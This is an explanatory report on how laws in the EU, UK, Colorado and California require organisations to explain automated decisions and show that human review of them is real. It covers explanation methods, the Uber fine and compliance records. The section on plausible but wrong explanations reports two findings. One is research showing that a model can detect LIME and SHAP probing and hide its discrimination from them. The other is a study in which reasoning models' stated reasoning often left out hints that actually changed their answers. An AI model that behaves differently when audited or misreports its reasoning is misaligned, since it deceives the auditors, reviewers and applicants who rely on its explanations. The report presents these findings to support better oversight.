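If one of our bank's officers genuinely reviews a refusal, the decision is not solely automated, and the right that CK relied on may not apply. The European Commission's *Article 86*, part of the AI Act, is broader. It covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask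 the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

To explain the system's role honestly, the bank needs a record of what the officer did with the score, not just a log entry that reads "refusal confirmed".

An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of the existing GDPR right. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, but that still includes the many decisions in which a person takes part, so it could matter most to organisations that rely on human review. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, a purpose that Article 86 itself does not state.

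It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a start date of 2 August 2026. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu supports that date, because the July 2026 amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 no system is legally high-risk and Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

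### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either give the specific reasons for refusing credit or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

On 26 May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a circular about "black-box" models, FedFin (2022) reported. The circular, which Visbanking's *CFPB* quotes, confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must disclose the "specific, principal reasons" for a refusal, even if they do not fully understand their own models. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, lenders also remain responsible when another company supplies the model or makes the decision. The CFPB narrowed other parts of Regulation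 B in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns notices giving the reasons for a refusal. Colorado's new law, covered in the next section, requires notices after adverse decisions in other fields as well.

The advantage of the American system is that a refused applicant hears about the reasons even if she doesn't know she has a right to them. Its weakness is that lenders can choose from standard phrases. The sample form in Regulation B includes both "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Unable to verify income". In our example, the first would lead the applicant to give up, while the second would prompt her to send a payslip. A lender whose software turns every low salary score into the first phrase would give her the wrong reason.

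### The Dutch draft

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published draft guidance on explaining solely automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation. An organisation always provides a *general* explanation, usually before the decision, of the categories of data it may use and their overall weight. On request, it provides a *specific* explanation covering the data it used about the affected person, the weight of each factor, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data led to the decision.

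The AP recommends presenting the explanation in layers. The first layer covers the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the data that mattered most, and the person can click through to more detail. The AP also advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", drawing on an Amsterdam court ruling. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) includes the AP's example of a bad explanation, in which a bank tells a refused applicant that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the improved version, the bank tells her that the loan amount was the most important factor.

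Organisations may limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or stop people from gaming the system, but only if the risk is concrete. They must still explain as much as they can, say that they have left something out and why, and tell the person about the right to complain to the AP or go to court.

The draft is strictest about opaque models, in which nobody can recover how the inputs relate to the output. According to PPC Land, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) thinks no current technique can explain such models well enough for automated decisions. An organisation must therefore check before deployment whether it can give the explanations it owes, so the duty to explain also limits which models it may use. The consultation closed on 26 May. *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop the AP held that month, announced the guidance for later in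 the year.

### How explanation methods work

The most reliable method is to use a model that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The AP's example is a formula for house prices in Groningen:

price = €100,000 + €5,000 × floor area in square metres

A model that adds €5,000 to a price estimate for each extra square metre needs no further explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reported that simpler models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on structured data, such as the contents of a loan application.

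Her argument is harder to apply to text. As Punzi and colleagues explain, a hiring tool that counts shared keywords is comparatively transparent but poor at recognising meaning. An employer could easily explain the tool's rejections, but the tool might reject a good candidate who described the right skill in different words.

For models that people cannot follow, *feature attributions* divide the output among the inputs. A widely used method called SHAP adds the facts about an applicant one at a time and records how much each changes the score. Because the order can matter, it averages over every possible order:

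φ_i = the average, over all orders, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Here φ_i is the attribution for fact i, S is the set of facts already added, and v(S) is the model's expected score when only those facts are known.

Suppose a model deducts 60 points only if an applicant has both a short work history and a large existing loan. If SHAP adds the work history first, the score doesn't change until it adds the loan, which lowers the score by 60 points. In the reverse order, the work history does so. SHAP averages the two orders, so each fact gets an attribution of −30. This divides the deduction fairly, but it is a poor guide for the applicant, who might conclude that repaying the loan would gain her 30 points when it would gain her 60.

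Attributions also depend on the comparison group, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. In our bank's scorecard, an applicant's salary of zero has an attribution of −75 if the average salary in the group is €2,500. If the bank compares her only with successful applicants, whose average salary is €3,500, the attribution becomes −105.

Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and has the model score them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. It chooses the alterations at random, so two runs can give different explanations.

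A *counterfactual* describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as a salary of €1,600. It requires no knowledge of how the model works, and people find it easy to understand. But one refusal may have dozens of true counterfactuals, and the organisation chooses which to show. The AP's draft describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically refused him a loan and discovered that he would have received it if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Many tools look only for changes that the applicant could make, such as borrowing less, so they would not have revealed the discrimination.

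### Why a plausible explanation can be wrong

SHAP, LIME and similar methods examine a model from outside after it has produced an output. They usually simplify the model, and the simplification can be inaccurate for the applicant who asked for the explanation. They also test the model on artificial applications, some of them impossible, such as one from a 19-year-old with 20 years of work experience.

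*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that a model can hide discrimination from these two explanation methods. The paper's test models discriminated by race on real data but switched to a harmless rule when they detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP use. The explanations then often pointed to an innocent factor. A bank is unlikely to build such a model by accident, but an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment should test the model on real applications rather than rely on the bank's own explanations.

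Language models cause a different problem because they can produce a fluent explanation on request. The AP does not accept such an explanation under the GDPR. In its example, a model answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9, and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. That explanation supports the answer but does not describe how the model reached it.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether that reasoning is complete by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but an employer cannot assume that a hiring tool's stated reasons are the ones that determined its ranking.

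An unfaithful explanation, one that misstates how the model reached its output, can still help a reviewer if it gives a reason the reviewer can check. If a hiring tool's explanation for a low ranking is that the candidate lacks a required licence, the recruiter can look for the licence in the CV, whatever actually produced the ranking. But under the C-203/22 judgment, the candidate is entitled to know the principles "actually applied", and a justification made up afterwards does not meet that standard.

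### What to store

To regenerate an explanation, an auditor needs the model version and the original inputs, which the audit trail described earlier already includes. The stored version must cover the software that prepares the data, because in our example that software turned a missing salary into zero. The bank should also store:

- *The settings of the explanation method.* For SHAP these include the comparison group, and for LIME the number that starts the random selection. For a counterfactual, the auditor needs to know which facts the search could change.
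- *The text shown* to the officer and the applicant, including the order in which it appeared and anything they could see only by clicking.

Without the settings, an auditor might calculate an attribution of −105, find −75 in the file and wrongly conclude that the bank had altered the figure. The stored text matters because a dispute may depend on what the bank told the applicant, whether or not the explanation was right. A rerun tests whether the explanation was accurate.

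Rerunning a decision is harder if the system uses a language model on a supplier's servers. The supplier may withdraw the model, and the same question can produce a different answer each time. The bank should therefore save the full instructions, the settings and the response when it makes the decision, and its contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model.

### Do explanations improve overriding?

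The TechDispatch report lists the belief that explainable AI improves human oversight as a flawed assumption, but it also recommends that a system's decisions be explainable. These positions are compatible because an explanation can be necessary for some purposes without making reviewers better at catching errors.

Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a treatment. Some descriptions came with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with an expert consensus and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve them. When a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians did significantly worse than with no recommendation.

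Bansal and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants either answered questions from a law school admission test or judged whether reviews were positive, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

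*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports more hopeful results from five studies in which a total of 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested exit easy to check. They also relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them more money.

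The results conflict less than they appear to. Explanations seem to help when they make errors easy to find. A person can check a highlighted route through a maze faster than they could solve the maze, and a route that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. But a list of symptoms that favour a drug does not prove that the drug is suitable, so checking the recommendation takes nearly as much work as choosing a treatment without it.

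Experiments with language models fit this account. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

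Incorrect explanations can also do lasting harm. Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be Fooled*, gave 160 people AI advice with explanations, some of them incorrect. When the advice was right but the explanation was wrong, people picked up faulty reasoning and later did worse at the task on their own. A bank that tests only whether its system's decisions are correct would miss this effect on its officers.

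None of these experiments involved loan officers working through a day's files, so the bank should run its own test. It could show explanations to half of its reviewers and plant the same errors in both groups' cases. It should count how many errors each group catches and how many correct decisions each group wrongly overturns. An explanation that only makes reviewers agree with the system more often will reduce both numbers.

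### Can anyone override well without an explanation?

The case for giving reviewers an explanation is strongest when they have only the file that the system has already used. Suppose the system lowers an applicant's score because it has confused her with someone of the same name who defaulted. An officer who sees only the score, 512, can reread the whole file and find nothing wrong. If the explanation includes "previous default", the officer can ask her about it. The Finnish case shows that discrimination can be just as hard to find, because the person's file may look ordinary.

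But the claim is too broad. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, described earlier, had no account of how the system calculated its scores, but they had the caller's report and resisted scores that were wrong. In our example, the officer relied on a payslip to override the second applicant's refusal, and the reason on the screen, "income too low", was misleading.

Reviewers need a way to tell when an output is wrong, and independent evidence is often better for this than an explanation of the model. A bank with a limited budget should probably show reviewers the source of each important input before it buys software that calculates attributions. If reviewers have no independent evidence and no time to gather any, an explanation may be all they have to go on, and the bank should doubt whether their review is meaningful.

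### Can logs and outcome checks replace explanations?

The best argument for relying on evidence of results rather than explanations comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients benefited because doctors had evidence of the results. By the same argument, it is more useful for a bank to know how often its system is wrong, and for whom, than to be able to produce a plausible paragraph about each refusal.

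This argument is largely right for an auditor, who does not need the bank's explanation if she has the stored model and inputs. She can change the salary, sex or mother tongue in 1,000 real applications and count how many results change. This test would have exposed the Finnish lender's rule without anyone having to complain, and it would be harder to manipulate than SHAP.

Evidence of a system's accuracy works less well as a substitute for an explanation when a bank has refused someone credit. A 98% accuracy rate does not tell the applicant whether hers is among the 2% of cases the system gets wrong. She cannot rerun the model, and outcome checks seldom cover refused applicants. A patient can stop taking a drug that does not work, but a refused applicant needs grounds to make the bank reconsider. The law does not allow the substitution either, since neither the GDPR nor the US rules on credit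 contain an exception for accurate systems.

Logs and outcome checks can improve a reviewer's later decisions, but they come too late for the current case. If the bank learns from them that refusals based on missing salaries are usually wrong, it can add a warning to the next such file. The warning gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the output, even without an explanation of the model.

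## Laws and rulings that make organisations show the review was real

People who challenge an automated decision seldom have the records that would show whether anyone reviewed it, so the outcome may depend on which side must prove that a review took place. European data protection law puts that burden on the organisation. Colorado has adopted a similar rule that takes effect in 2027, but California's privacy rules have no equivalent.

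### The €825 million fine on Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about those decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, took the complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL. The AP handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

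Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it (Sterling, Reuters, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The AP found that the software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low.

The AP concluded that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 13, which covers what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the Article 22 finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Amsterdam rulings of 2023 instead concerned whether review by Uber's staff was more than symbolic.

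Uber disputes the findings. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension. It also said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Even a brief suspension can have a significant effect, because a driver who cannot work loses that day's income.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for losing an account, and it leaves out temporary suspensions. But Uber can still fairly question the size of the fine, which the AP calculated as a fraction of the company's 2025 turnover.

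Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet made a final ruling. A Swiss digital rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

### Which records could rebut such a finding

A company would first need to prove the order of events. Suppose the software flags a driver at 14:02 and blocks the account in the same minute. At 16:30 an employee looks at the trip, finds that a road closure explains the detour, and restores the account. The records show that the employee reversed the suspension competently, but also that no person took part in imposing it. Similarly, if a person carefully reviews a case before a permanent deactivation, an earlier automatic suspension is still an automated decision.

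To show that a person decided, the company would need a log recording that the employee confirmed the block before it happened. The company would also need to show what she looked at, why she agreed, and that she could have refused. A policy that requires review is much weaker evidence because it only shows what staff were supposed to do.

Staffing records can support or undermine the individual files. If four reviewers each work seven hours and together confirm 1,680 deactivations in a day, they have spent an average of one minute on each. The company may be able to defend one minute for a simple case, such as a driver using someone else's account, but would struggle to defend it for a disputed pattern of detours. After the Amsterdam rulings, the company should also keep evidence of the reviewers' training and qualifications.

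For the Article 13 finding, the company would need different records: the privacy notice that applied on the day it collected the driver's data, and evidence that the driver received it. A notice that the company improved in 2023 is not evidence of what a driver knew in 2019.

Organisations would have to keep all of these records for a long time. The earliest events in the Uber case were eight years before the fine, so a company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have lost them long before the AP's decision. Organisations have reason to pause deletion when they receive a complaint, just as they do when they know of a fault.

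### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK has made solely automated decisions easier to justify. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A lender whose officers nearly always follow a credit score would therefore struggle to show that they were meaningfully involved. The EU court reached a similar result in the SCHUFA case by treating the score itself as the decision.

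Article 22B keeps strict conditions for significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, an organisation no longer has to meet one of the EU's three exceptions. If our bank were in the UK, it could automate its refusals without proving that this was necessary for a contract.

In exchange, Article 22C requires the bank to tell applicants about such decisions and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The bank therefore has less reason to pretend that an officer decided. But if it claims that officers were meaningfully involved, it avoids these safeguards, and the UK GDPR's accountability principle requires it to have evidence for that claim.

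The ICO, the UK regulator, describes what that involvement should look like in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers must play an active part and have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other factors into account, such as the payslip in our example.

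Article 22D lets a minister make regulations about what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. Regulations could give companies more certainty but could also approve an arrangement that works poorly in practice. For instance, a rule that accepted any review by a trained employee would accept reviews by an employee who had 12 seconds per file.

### Colorado's new rights after a refusal

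Colorado's law applies to many decisions in which a person makes the final choice. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 law on AI. The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It exempts some organisations, including many insurers and health-care providers.

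The law covers a system whose output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Before using the system this way, the deployer must give clear notice. A prominent link or sign where people apply is enough.

If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language statement. It must describe the decision and the system's role in it, and explain how to request more information and exercise the rights to correction and review. Lenders can use the notice that federal credit law already requires if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

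Describing the system's role accurately may be the hardest part. An August draft of the attorney general's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required the statement to describe the role of any human reviewer. Its example was an employer that gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. An employer could not truthfully give that description if its managers use the score however they like.

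The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data. This right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If our bank lent in Colorado, the woman with the steady job could have her salary corrected from zero to €3,300, but could not make the bank correct her score of 512. To change the refusal, she would need the right to human review and reconsideration.

The law defines *meaningful human review* in unusual detail. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". In our example, the payslip would be primary evidence, but the score would not. She also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the kinds of input used and the main factors behind the output.

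However, the deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This limit could matter most when a fault affects thousands of people and many of them request a review. A deployer that refuses a review on this ground should record the number of requests, the staff available and the cheaper forms of review it considered.

The attorney general, Phil Weiser, adopted the detailed rules on 19 November. They were still not final by early December, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. Under these rules, a deployer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review.

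These deadlines may be too long for job applicants. If an employer sends its statement on day 30 and the applicant asks for a review that day, the employer can take until day 75 to finish. By then it may have filled the job. The employer can shorten the wait by sending the statement with the rejection, but the applicant can only respond quickly.

For at least three years after each decision, deployers must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The law's examples include version identifiers and logs of changes to the system, but not reviewers' notes. A deployer will still need those notes to prove that a reviewer considered the evidence.

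### A score that the decision-maker saw

Under the adopted rules, a system is presumed to influence a decision if it produces an output about a person, such as a score, rank or recommendation, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence. This is the strongest provision in these laws against the common claim that the software only advises and a person decides.

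Staney describes an example from the rules in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager simply hires the person at the top of a ranked list, the employer has nothing to rebut it with.

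An organisation can show that a review was real with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output. That person must have had the time reasonably necessary for the review, the authority to conduct it and expertise in the subject. Decisions that went against the system's output also count as evidence.

The last item needs care because disagreement does not establish good judgement, as the two reviewers with identical override rates showed. An employer could even encourage managers to reject a few recommendations to create a favourable record. It would make a more convincing case by showing why a manager disagreed in particular cases and what evidence she had.

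The August version of the presumption was narrower because it also required the output to match the final decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026). Removing that condition makes sense because a score can influence a decision without determining it. For example, a manager who sees a very low score may offer a candidate a junior post instead of rejecting her.

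The presumption determines whether the law covers the system's use in a decision, not whether the decision was fair or the deployer discriminated. An employer that rebuts it does not owe the candidate the statement, the correction process or the second review, so better evidence about the first review can leave the candidate with fewer rights under this law.

A recruiter with three hours to review 200 ranked applications has an average of 54 seconds for each. If the log shows that she opened only the top 20 and spent nine minutes on each, the employer may be able to rebut the presumption for those 20 applicants. It cannot do so for the other 180, because she rejected them on their rank alone. They should receive statements and have the chance to ask for a review. An employer that kept only an average reading time could not separate the two groups.

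The law covers employment only where there is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes activities relating to some fraud-prevention technology. If a company's fraud software suspends the account of a driver who is an independent contractor, the driver may therefore have no rights under the law. The drivers in the Dutch case did not face that obstacle, because Article 22 of the GDPR does not depend on employment status.

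Enforcement is on hold because in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier law (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Staney reports that the court's order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The duties still start on 1 January, but deployers face little immediate risk of a penalty.

Even without the lawsuit, only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation he thinks can be corrected, although he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half an extra full-time employee. With so few staff, the department would probably have to rely on complaints to find companies whose reviews exist only on paper.

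### California's privacy rules

In September 2025, California's privacy agency received final approval for its rules on automated decisions (PYMNTS, *California Gives Final Approval to New Regs*, 2025). The main duties start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) finds that California's rules apply to far fewer systems than Colorado's.

California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. They cover only technology that is used to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A spreadsheet can qualify if it replaces a person's decision, according to the National Law Review, whereas Colorado excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

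A system does not substantially replace a person if there is genuine *human involvement*. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. These conditions resemble Colorado's, but a score is not presumed to have mattered just because someone saw it.

A business can therefore conclude that its reviewers meet the test, treat its software as outside the rules and tell applicants nothing. If it is wrong, applicants are unlikely to find out, because they never receive a notice. The business should keep the evidence for its conclusion, since the agency may ask for it years later.

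Businesses covered by the rules must give more information in advance than Colorado requires. Their notice must explain how the system works, what part people play in the decision and what happens to those who opt out. People can also ask how the system reached its output and how the business used that output.

The business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person with authority to overturn it. It need not offer either option for some hiring tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the job, provided that the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Employment discrimination law still protects applicants rejected by these tools.

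### SB 947 and the duty to corroborate

A second California law, SB 947, requires employers to corroborate an automated system's output before using it to discipline or dismiss a worker. The law is narrower than the first but may do more to change what managers do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill the year before, and it takes effect in July 2027.

This shifts attention from the reviewer to the evidence. Suppose warehouse software reports that a worker was idle for 40 minutes. A manager who opens the same scanner data and sees the same gap has checked the report but has not corroborated it in the ordinary sense of the word. She needs a separate source, such as the maintenance log or the shift supervisor's account. The log might show that the conveyor had broken down, which she could not have learned from the scanner data.

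A similar duty would have sent the officers who reviewed Robodebt debts to look for payslips or bank statements.

Corroboration can still be circular. A supervisor's poor rating is not independent evidence if the supervisor wrote it after reading the software's productivity report. Managers may also look for facts that support the output and ignore the rest. The employer should therefore record where each piece of evidence came from, whether its author had seen the output, and any evidence that contradicted the output.

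California's employment discrimination rules already require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Employers would be wise to keep corroborating evidence of human review for just as long, because the software's data alone cannot show that anyone looked beyond it.

### Who has to prove what

The table compares the four regimes that cover decisions in several fields. It leaves out SB 947 because that bill covers a narrower set of decisions by employers.

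| Regime | Trigger | What counts as review | Who must prove it | How long to keep records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A person with authority and competence considers the relevant data before the decision | The organisation, which must be able to demonstrate compliance | No fixed period | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover; compensation |
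| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | An active reviewer weighs up the output and other factors, and can reject it | The organisation, under the same principle | No fixed period | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher; compensation |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | An output that materially influences a decision | To rebut the presumption: independent review of other substantial information, with enough time, authority and expertise | The deployer, once the presumption applies | At least three years after the decision | Action by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |
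| California: privacy rules | An output that replaces or substantially replaces a person's decision | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | No presumption against the business | At least two years for people's requests and the responses | Penalties sought by the privacy agency or attorney general |

The burden of proof matters most when records are missing. If a company says that an employee reviewed a rejection but has no note, no access log and no one who remembers the case, the lack of evidence counts against the company under the GDPR or Colorado's presumption. Without a presumption, a regulator may be unable to prove that the employee did nothing. A company could then be better off with poor records than with accurate records of a rushed review.

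Colorado's presumption reduces that advantage, but companies have to keep their records for only three years. If events like those in the Uber case took place in 2027, a Colorado company could delete its records in 2030 unless another law required it to keep them. A regulator that took as long as the AP did would then have no records to examine.

### Objections from business and from workers

Business groups object mainly to the cost and the timetable. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, told Colorado's attorney general that its members might have two months or less between the final rules and the start date. To offer meaningful human review, they would have to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to primary evidence and build systems to document their work.

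The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) also complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The department had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that this statement does not bind it. These complaints are reasonable. The court's order gives companies some temporary relief, but they cannot plan around it because they do not know when the judge will rule.

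The Chamber's argument that the attorney general should narrow the presumption to match the law's definition of material influence is weaker. The legislature expressly allowed him to clarify that definition with "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". The Chamber had itself asked in September for objective indicators of meaningful human involvement (Crenshaw, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, 2026), and time, authority and access to other evidence are fairly objective.

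AFSA also considers the rebuttal factors a poor fit for lenders that make large numbers of credit decisions. It is right that nobody can independently study every application at that volume, but this suggests that the score influences the decisions, in which case the presumption is correct.

Such a lender can accept that the law applies, send the statements, and review a refusal only when the person asks. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people a month. If 5% of them request a review and each review takes 40 minutes, the work takes about 33 hours. An independent review of all 1,000 at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, and would probably be worse. Reviewing only on request depends on people understanding the statement well enough to use it, and a low number of requests may mean that they did not.

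These rules may also lead companies to produce more paperwork. If a form asks whether the reviewer considered all the relevant information, every reviewer will tick "yes". The company then has complete records that prove very little, and the reviewer has less time for the applicant. The access logs and short case notes described earlier would prove more and take little of the reviewer's time.

Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, says he cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision. Companies measured how fast recruiters worked. Many bought ranking tools so that a smaller team could handle more applications, and may now have to justify the time this saved.

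Worker groups make the opposite complaint, that a person's signature satisfies the laws too easily. Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers in the Amsterdam cases, and the unions behind California's "No Robo Bosses" bills argue that a manager who signs off a computer's recommendation has not necessarily made a decision, because the manager may have no time to investigate and may fear the consequences of disagreeing.

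Employers can rightly say that a manager who signs off on a decision accepts responsibility for it. A regulator cannot know what she was thinking, but it can find out whether she had anything to read besides the system's output and how long she spent on it. The Colorado rules reflect this. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which says that claiming a person made the final call "is not, by itself, a rebuttal".

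The workers' objection still partly applies to all the regimes in the table. The regimes' tests mostly cover the conditions for a good review, such as authority, training and access to evidence, but the doctors and recruiters in the experiments described earlier often had good conditions and still followed bad advice. None of the regimes expressly requires an organisation to plant errors and report how many its reviewers catch, although the results would be among the best evidence it could offer that its reviews are real.

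Applicants also need information they can use to challenge a decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, argues that a right to review must let people identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. It calls for records of what reviewers actually considered. Consumer groups including EPIC also urged the attorney general to strengthen the rules. The reviewer's record would help most if applicants could see it before asking for reconsideration, because they could then point out evidence the reviewer had missed, such as an unopened payslip.

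### The European regulators' action on recruitment in 2027

European data protection authorities have chosen recruitment as the subject of their joint enforcement action for 2027. The European Data Protection Board coordinates these yearly actions, and national authorities choose whether to take part. Some send organisations a questionnaire to gather facts, while others open formal investigations. The board then combines the findings in a report.

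The action concerns data protection in recruitment, and automated selection is only one of the things authorities may examine. It gives them a chance to test employers' claims about human review before the AI Act's duties for hiring systems start in December 2027. An authority could ask an employer for a sample of rejections and compare the time of each with the recruiter's access log. If nobody had opened an application before it was rejected, the employer could not credibly say that a recruiter had decided the case.

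In the Netherlands, employers usually delete a rejected applicant's data within four weeks of the end of the hiring procedure, unless the applicant agrees to a longer period. This protects applicants' privacy but also removes the evidence of how the employer treated them. An employer could delete the CV but keep a short record of the review under a code instead of a name. If it gave the applicant the code with the rejection, an investigator could later match the record to the applicant's own copy of the CV.
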